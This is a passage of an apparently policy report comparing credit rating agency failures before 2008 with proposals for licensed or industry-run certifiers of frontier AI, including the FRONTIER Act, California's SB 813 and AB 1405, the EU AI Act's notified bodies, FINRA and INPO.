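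The agency's staff had adjusted the model's results, upward in 84% of cases. On average, the adjustments added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA slice. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst under the model, the model supported an AAA slice of 42.6%, but the agency granted 69.4%. For the fifth that did best, the adjustment was close to zero. Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons an analyst might have for overruling the model, such as the manager's experience and insurance on the CDO, but these did not account for the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later, which would be hard to explain if the analysts had known something the model left out.

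Griffin and Tang also compared the CDOs with the agency's limit on default risk for an AAA security. Only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued before April 2007 met that limit, and most of the rest met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the agency would have rated the slices BBB on average if it had followed its model and its limits.

It is less clear whether issuers got these results by shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz compared about 28,000 structured securities by the number of agencies that had rated them. After adjusting for the type and age of the security, they found that those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, and those rated only by S&P did worst. One would expect this if some issuers had picked the most generous agency. But more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, so shopping of this simple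 kind can't explain most of the collapse. Without the adjustments for type and age, securities with one rating were actually downgraded less often than those with three (12.8% compared with 21.8%).

*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of how Moody's and S&P rated CDOs, offers a way to reconcile these findings. AAA slices rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Each agency also tended to adjust its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If the stricter agency matches the more generous one, the issuer gets two high ratings and has no need to leave either agency out.

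Large issuers seem to have received especially generous ratings. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared deals by large and small issuers from 2000 to 2006. The agencies gave AAA ratings to a larger share of the large issuers' deals, and the prices of those securities fell further when the market turned, particularly for securities issued between 2004 and 2006. Their paper *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* adds that even the AAA securities large issuers sold in those three years paid higher interest from the start than similar ones from small issuers. Some buyers evidently suspected that the ratings were generous and wanted compensation. They still bought the securities, as one would expect if they needed a high rating more than a safe investment.

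### The agencies' defense

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, testified to Congress in October 2008 that nobody had produced evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and that the SEC's examination had not found S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, two of the agencies' more damaging critics, largely agree that this described the record at the time. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, and the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones.

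Sharma also said that virtually no one had foreseen the collapse, whether homeowners, banks, regulators or investors. The losses partly support this. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch created CDOs, knew what was in them, and still wrote down $34 billion and $26 billion on those they held. Another study that Griffin and Tang cite found that the prices of an index of corporate credit risk between 2003 and 2005 implied losses of 35% about once in 763 years. So people risking their own money also thought simultaneous defaults were extremely unlikely.

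In January 2003, two risk specialists, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, warned that the usual models ignored how economic shocks hit many borrowers together, and that model error might account for more of the apparent value of collateralized debt obligations than investors would like to admit. Senate investigators later concluded that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about the poor loans and lax lending standards in the years before the crisis. They also argued that accurate ratings would have slowed the market and so reduced the agencies' profits. Between 2002 and 2007, the three largest agencies doubled their annual revenue to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex securities, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

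The defense therefore reasonably explains why the models were wrong, but not why one agency departed from its model so often, and nearly always in the client's favor. The inquiry commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Four commissioners dissented from the report.

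### Why corporate ratings did better

Companies also pay for the ratings of their bonds and can offer the business to another agency, so corporate ratings are another test, after UL, of whether client-pays is enough to ruin a certifier. Benmelech and Dlugosz compared Moody's downgrades in the two markets:

| Year | Structured securities downgraded | Average size, in notches | Corporate bonds downgraded | Average size, in notches |
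|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.1% | 2.9 | 30.2% | 1.8 |
| 2006 | 1.2% | 2.5 | 13.9% | 1.3 |
| 2007 | 7.2% | 4.7 | 11.2% | 1.4 |
| 2008, to September | 6.7% | 5.6 | 10.4% | 2.2 |

Moody's downgraded corporate bonds more often, but by much less. Even in 2002, after a wave of bankruptcies, the average cut was under two notches. Moody's downgraded very few AAA corporate bonds between 1984 and 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that the corporate ratings matched the underlying risk well and that the structured ratings had been too high from the start. Small cuts may also mean that an agency was slow to react, so the table makes the corporate ratings look somewhat better than they were, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

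The agencies probably misjudged mortgage securities partly because they had far more experience rating companies. They had rated corporate bonds through many recessions, whereas CDOs made from other structured securities first appeared in 1999 and had mostly held risky mortgages only since 2003. None of these CDOs had been through a nationwide fall in house prices.

Complexity also made errors more damaging. A mistake about one company affects that company's bonds, but a mistake about correlation affected every CDO that an agency rated with the same model. The effect was largest for CDOs made from slices of other securities, because the same error entered the calculation twice.

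Large mortgage issuers also had more bargaining power than most corporate borrowers. Moody's corporate database covers more than 11,000 companies and other corporate borrowers, most of which bring an agency only occasional work. A large mortgage issuer brought one deal after another, and He and colleagues' results suggest that agencies treated it better as a result.

The most important difference may be that an issuer can design a structured security to get a particular rating. A company has to reduce its debts or earn more to improve its rating, but a bank assembling a CDO could change the size of the slices or the loans in the pool until it got the rating it wanted. Griffin and Tang note that the agencies gave these banks free access to their rating software, so a bank usually knew the likely result before it applied. It could then look for combinations that scored well under the model,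 including those that scored well only because the model was wrong.

Manufacturers also design breakers to pass UL's test, but that does little harm, because a breaker that passes does cut the power at the currents tested. Passing the rating model showed only that a CDO would hold up if the model's assumptions about the economy were right, and nobody could stage a housing crash to test whether an AAA slice would survive it.

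An earlier warning came in 2002 and 2003, when Moody's issued many downgrades of CDOs that held junk bonds. Sales of new ones fell to 2.4% of their peak. Buyers abandoned that product but kept trusting the agencies' ratings of the next one, which was made from mortgages.

### After the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased supervision of the agencies but left issuers paying them. The SEC must now examine every registered agency each year, including how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it follows its own methods. The SEC is still not allowed to regulate the methods or the resulting ratings. The SEC (2025) therefore warns that registration is not a "seal of approval" and leaves users to judge the quality of a rating. OSHA has more control over product laboratories, since it decides which test standards each may use.

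The examinations do find problems. One small agency measured its analysts' performance in a way that encouraged them to produce ratings as fast as possible, whatever the quality. It dropped the system after the SEC's staff objected. In 2022, the staff found that a small agency had not gathered and analyzed all the important facts behind a rating, and two years later the agency had still not fixed the weakness.

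Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, as Senator LeMieux had wanted. Much of the demand for particular grades survived because state-regulated insurance companies still commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they need. Some investors have similar rules. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts ratings only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs, according to an opinion article in Open Banker.

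Those three agencies held 94% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007, and earned 92% of the industry's revenue. The totals are a little misleading, because three quarters of the ratings are for government securities, where smaller agencies hardly compete. The market for new mortgage securities has changed much more. In the first half of 2024, Fitch rated 63% of them by value, and two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, rated 46% and 42%. S&P rated 15% and Moody's 13%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.) *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch was still first in the second quarter of 2026, when DBRS and Moody's both gained share.

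Smaller agencies have also grown in private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other nonbank firms. Many ratings there are private, seen only by the issuer and selected investors, so outside researchers can't easily check them as Benmelech and Dlugosz checked Moody's ratings. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. A study in June 2026 found that ratings in this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026).

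Egan-Jones, one of the main firms in this business, issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or more than two a week for each analyst (Stenlund, *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, 2026). An SEC rule forbids an agency to rate any client that provides 10% or more of the agency's annual revenue. Egan-Jones sought a temporary exemption after one client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, but the SEC refused it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

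## The case for competing certifiers licensed by government

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) treats the rating agencies as a warning, but it too would have companies choose and pay their own certifiers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the certifiers' clients. Hadfield and Clark blame the agencies' failure on a lack of formal oversight and on the legal protection the agencies had when they were wrong. Under their proposal, government would license several competing certifiers and revoke the license of any that became lax.

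### Public goals and private methods

Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019. A government first sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every car company must hire one of them, but can choose which and switch later. The private regulator sets rules for its clients, monitors them and, if the government authorizes it, collects fines. It might require continuous data from the cars and use machine learning to find dangerous driving before it causes an accident. It would have more power than UL, which can only grant, refuse or withdraw its mark.

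Some risks have no accident rate to measure. Hadfield and Clark consider one of these, the risk that a frontier model helps somebody make a biological weapon. In their example, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts decides which companies get licenses. At first the experts apply only a general principle, that a company's testing should justify "high confidence" that even a state-of-the-art attack on the model would not make non-state groups better at producing certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence. They re-examine the licensed companies frequently and add more specific requirements or numbers over time.

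Others who favor licensed certifiers would let developers decide whether to hire one. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House that year, proposed that licensed private bodies certify developers who opt in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The first version of California's SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, offered developers a similar bargain. Legal protection gives developers a motive to join that a voluntary scheme otherwise lacks. It also gives them some reason to avoid a certifier that may lose its license, because they would presumably lose the protection along with the certificate.

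### The case against agency rules and industry standards

Hadfield and Clark object to agency rules because they think governments can't write technical requirements quickly or well enough. They argue that hiring better engineers would not solve this, because agencies are not set up to take the financial risks of inventing new technology. They cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. If developers had to buy regulatory services, investors would have a reason to fund companies that invent better tests, and could fund several approaches at once. Engineers who now do safety work inside AI companies could leave to start such businesses.

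China has prescribed the tests themselves. Its standard for generative AI requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the others. China produced these requirements quickly, and a developer can easily tell whether it complies. But Hadfield and Clark note that the requirements' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown, and a model could meet both limits while helping with dangerous requests that the questions don't cover.

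Hadfield and Clark object to industry standards for a different reason. They accept that industry has the technical knowledge, but they think its committees end up deciding political questions. In 2021, for example, the International Organization for Standardization published a report on bias in AI that assesses bias with a set of statistical measures. In the rest of the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public. Hadfield and Clark argue that competition between standards bodies might produce more detailed standards but would not make anybody answerable for choices like this one, whereas in a regulatory market the government would make those choices.

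They also expect the approach to work across borders. An attempt to harmonize countries' rules on medical devices began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. With licensed certifiers, countries would not have to agree on rules. One country might license a certifier that audits the training data of a facial-recognition system, while another might accept only certifiers that test the finished system. A company could enter both markets by hiring a certifier that both countries license.

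The argument against agencies seems weaker than the argument against industry standards. Before it grants a license, the government has to judge whether a red-teaming company's methods are good enough, which takes much of the same expertise as judging the model. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would need this expertise. Licensing would still save the government from inventing the methods, and the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But that second advantage mostly disappears for frontier models, which have about as few developers as there would be certifiers.

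### The risk of a race to the bottom

Certifiers that compete for clients may be lenient to win them, and there is some evidence of this in other industries. Hadfield and Clark reply that the license sets the quality of the service in advance, so certifiers would compete only on cost and efficiency. A certifier that lowered its standards to win business would risk losing its license, and its competitors would have a motive to expose it. Having several certifiers would also give the government several sources of information about the industry.

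OSHA's laboratories also compete, but they test to the same standards, which makes a careless test easier to expose. In a regulatory market, each certifier has its own methods. If one passes a model that another would have failed, it may be hard to tell whether the first was careless or tested for different things.

The reply also assumes that the government can see bad outcomes. It can count car accidents and notice within a year or two that one certifier's clients have too many, but nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. A lax certifier of frontier models could look as good as a strict one for years, much as AAA-rated mortgage securities looked sound until house prices fell.

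Competition may also fail to develop. Hadfield and Clark warn that if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, they can hardly support several certifiers that each need several clients. Frontier AI is close to this situation. If all six companies in the White House agreement hired the same certifier and paid equal fees, each would supply 17% of the certifier's revenue from frontier work. A certifier that did only frontier work therefore could not meet the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies. A large accounting firm could, but it might also hope to sell other services to the same AI company.

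To keep the market competitive, Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. Such rules would make it just as easy for a company to leave a strict certifier as a slow or expensive one. In June 2026, Clark's company, Anthropic, suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators so that none would depend on a particular developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill. Weil would go further and have certifiers answer to the insurers that pay for harm.

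Hadfield and Clark concede that their model can't make up for a government unwilling to regulate the technology industry. Whether licensed certifiers stay strict would therefore depend heavily on the details of the law and on the officials who enforce it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American version is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

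The bill sorts companies into three tiers. The amounts of money are totals for the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
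| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate |

The annual auditor only checks whether a company follows its own rules. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the rules and practices are good enough, and it covers models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. A company would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take clients, or 90 days after the company reaches the top tier, whichever is later.

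A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses. The bill contains no technical tests. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its own benchmarks and methods, how it would correct problems, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. As with OSHA's "complete independence", that independence has to be compatible with the certifier taking fees from the companies it reviews.

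The IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore can't receive a damaging report first and negotiate over it before the government sees it, although the bill doesn't rule out informal discussion of drafts. Several deadlines follow:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any problems.
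- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days. The IVO can't block a release itself, and developers don't need its approval to release a model. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings.

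The bill has fuller conflict-of-interest rules for the annual compliance audits than for IVOs, even though auditing is the easier job. It forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. It has no such bans for IVOs. Instead, it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. In each report, a senior official of the IVO must certify that the IVO has no conflicts under those rules. The Under Secretary could apply both bans to IVOs, but the bill doesn't require it.

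The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and the developer failed to make the corrections it recommended.
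- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its duties under the bill.

The provision on failing models comes closest to the outcome test that Hadfield and Clark want. The exception rewards an IVO for putting its warnings in writing, which may encourage frank reports or just long lists of recommendations. The outcome itself is vague. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $200 billion in benefits from a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes on a literal reading, even if the people who would suffer the damage get few of the benefits.

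Losing the license is also nearly the only penalty an IVO would face, because the bill makes it immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark had named a similar legal protection as one reason the rating agencies failed.

### Supporters and critics of the federal bill

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far on the risks of frontier AI. His main argument is that it keeps technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. He also expects a market of IVOs to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Each IVO would build a track record, and developers would avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could still prefer a lenient IVO. King relies on the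 license to keep IVOs strict, as Hadfield and Clark do.

King criticizes the thresholds because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to count as very large. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would therefore not need an IVO. Without revenue, it would not count as a large developer either, so it would not even need the yearly compliance audit. King would apply the top tier to any company that exceeds either limit.

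The other flaw is that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing, that model could fall outside the law. King would allow changes in both directions and would also cover models that score high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

The fiercest opposition has been to federal preemption, or overriding state law. The bill grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption to audits, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. King defends the remaining preemption by arguing that conflicting state rules could force companies to build separate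 products, and points out that states would generally keep their power over how people use AI. The change satisfied some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, but it doesn't define "new". A court might have to decide whether a state could still enforce an audit law it had already passed.

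The sponsors do not seem to take a competitive market for granted. Their bill requires GAO to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers that keep others out and any threats to their independence.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a status that an AI auditor can apply for, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

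SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's proposal. In the first version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. They would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting their requirements. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that the legislature dropped this presumption when it replaced the Attorney General's role with a state commission on AI standards. The January 5, 2026 version already included the commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

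By June, the bill called for the commission to write two levels of standards. One would have set the minimum for complying with state law. The other, an "advanced safety standard", would have been for companies that wanted to show they did substantially better, and IVOs would have specialized in judging whether companies met it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a permanent commission could keep standards current, which a statute can't do. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, liked that the state would choose the outcomes and independent experts would verify them.

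Business groups criticized this version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could judge AI standards for fields as different as health care and finance, when established standards bodies use thousands of specialists. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual public procedure for making regulations. TechNet, a trade association, feared that each state would develop its own definition of good practice and that some would be technically incompatible. The committee's staff suggested that working groups of specialists could prepare the standards.

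The legislature kept the working groups but dropped the commission and both levels of standards. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept fees at market rates from a company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. It must not depend on the company operationally or let the company control its conclusions. In deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

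Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework in his bill, SB 813, as voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. A court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. This gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit than a presumption of reasonable care would. UL's early clients wanted its label because insurers and inspectors asked for it. SB 813 will probably attract few developers unless somebody with similar influence asks for an IVO's report.

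The law also does not have the government decide how much AI risk is acceptable, which is the step that was supposed to make the model democratic. California will decide who is competent to assess risk, but applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system. In the terms used earlier, SB 813 is a form of accreditation. It could become a regulatory market only if a later law set required outcomes and gave developers a reason to participate.

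AB 1405 requires California to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. Registered auditors must pay a yearly fee, and members of the public can report their misconduct. They may not audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence, or look for a job there during the audit. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because they already have a professional regulator.

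This law also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier draft would have opened the registry in 2027. It would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Without the first rule, an auditor can finish a favorable report and apply for a job with the client soon afterward.

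The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures or rules of conduct. Supporters largely agreed, but saw this as a reason to support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that the lack of rules on who may test AI and what the tests should measure would become harder to defend as systems grew more capable. The registry supplies some rules of conduct, but the two laws leave most procedures to the auditors and the working groups.

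### Audits in other states and notified bodies in Europe

Illinois went further with a law, signed by Governor JB Pritzker in July 2026, that requires independent audits of major frontier developers every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, written before the signing, the bill covered developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need. They report on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law, and the company publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

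The Illinois audit resembles the lower of the FRONTIER Act's two checks because it covers compliance, not whether a company's precautions are sufficient. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for AI if the trade associations in California are right.

Other states have taken up the idea on a smaller scale. In its letter opposing SB 813, TechNet cites a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for IVOs in Ohio's HB 628 as examples of the patchwork of state laws it fears.

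The European Union has long had competing certifiers under government license. National authorities designate "notified bodies", which check products such as medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this system to some high-risk AI. If a product already needs a notified body, the AI inside it goes through the same process. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the company assesses its own system. The main exception is biometric systems, which need a notified body unless the company has fully applied the EU's official standards.

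Under the AI Act, a notified body examines a company's quality management and technical documents, and can ask for the training data and, if necessary, access to the model. It must be independent of the company and the company's competitors, and must normally carry liability insurance. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years. The national authority can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation.

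Notified bodies resemble OSHA's laboratories more than they resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. European standards organizations write the technical standards, so notified bodies have little room to compete by inventing better methods. Hadfield and Clark expect better methods to be the main benefit of a market, and they also criticize the EU for leaving so many decisions to the standards organizations.

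Under the original timetable, the rules on high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026 and those on AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were not ready.

The AI Act makes developers evaluate their most capable general-purpose models themselves, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. It doesn't require a notified body to check a frontier model as such. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and they would work for the Commission instead of the developer.

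## The case for a single standards body run by the industry

Developers can't shop for a lenient certifier if there is only one. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body in July 2026, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up themselves. The industry would pay for it and help to run it, as brokers do with FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that the proposals use as a model.

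### Why one body might be better than several

Competition between rating agencies did damage even when issuers did not switch agencies, because each agency tended to raise its ratings when its rival was more lenient. A sole certifier has no rival to match, and it can fail a model without losing the client, as UL could with products for most of the twentieth century. However, economic theory suggests that a monopoly certifier may choose to reveal very little information.

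A single body would also keep scarce experts together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and says that private companies increasingly employ them. Suppose 100 of them were willing to work for certifiers. If five competing certifiers had 20 each, each could assign only six or seven people to each of biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. One body could assign 30 to each. It would also use the same tests for every model, so customers and governments could compare the results.

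A single body would learn about incidents at every company and could warn the others. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania about the incident. Eighteen months later, they made the same mistake after the same kind of failure, and about half the reactor core melted.

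A private body can change its rules faster than an agency usually can. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests updating the tests for AI models perhaps every quarter.

Developers also have a reason to want each other's models checked, because if one company's model causes a disaster, legislators may restrict every company's models. This gives a developer no reason to want strict tests from a certifier it hires for its own models. In a common body, however, each developer might accept strict tests for itself in order to impose them on its rivals.

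### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors daily trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. About 3,200 firms belong, and a firm that dislikes FINRA can't switch to a competitor.

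A new brokerage has to show FINRA that it has enough capital and competent supervisors, and its brokers must pass exams. It pays yearly fees that depend mainly on its revenue and staff size. FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms about once a year and the rest at least once every four years. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar anyone from the industry for refusing.

Firms settle most disciplinary cases. If a firm contests one, it goes to a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two members from the industry. The panel can impose a fine, suspend or bar a broker, or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

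The SEC also inspects FINRA and approves most changes to its rules, which can take up to 240 days. FINRA's powers are lawful partly because of this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution doesn't let a private body put a firm out of business without government review. An AI body with the power to keep models off the market would presumably need a government agency to supervise it too, and that agency would need enough expertise to know when the body was wrong.

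### What FINRA has missed

FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, failed to stop the two largest investment frauds of their time. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member, and Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, then a subsidiary of NASD. Allen Stanford's brokerage, also a member, sold certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua in a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The committee found that staff had not pursued these warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their jurisdiction. FINRA had no authority over the investment-advice business in which Madoff committed his fraud, but the committee thought FINRA's examiners had still missed chances to ask questions.

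The SEC, which did have authority over Madoff's advice business, also missed the fraud despite receiving several detailed complaints. Both failures are therefore better evidence of weak examination than of a flaw specific to self-regulation.

Everyday misconduct is more revealing because it is common enough to measure. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or a penalty from a regulator. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already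 common.

The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, but FINRA held all these records, could bar people from the industry, and still left many repeat offenders in business. Compulsory membership prevents firms from escaping a regulator, but the regulator may still be lenient.

FINRA's critics blame the faults they see in it on its dependence on the firms it supervises. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Senator Elizabeth Warren among those who think FINRA favors the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a fine of several million dollars now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, searched public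 records of complaints and penalties and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients sue brokerages, so it may have judged firms too strictly, but it is still hard to defend FINRA's decision not to label any.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example, and the harm it could cause is closer in scale to that of AI. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, and every utility with a reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

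INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the people on the team are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who know from experience what a badly run control room looks like. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and checking equipment and records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

INPO keeps the grades confidential, so utilities can be frank with inspectors without giving material to journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers, and INPO can share the lessons of one plant's mistakes with the rest. Rees says INPO's president went through the results at a private yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where those with poor grades had to face the others. The public has to trust the system, because outsiders can't check whether the grades predict safety in the way that Egan and colleagues could check FINRA's advisers.

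Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership in INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

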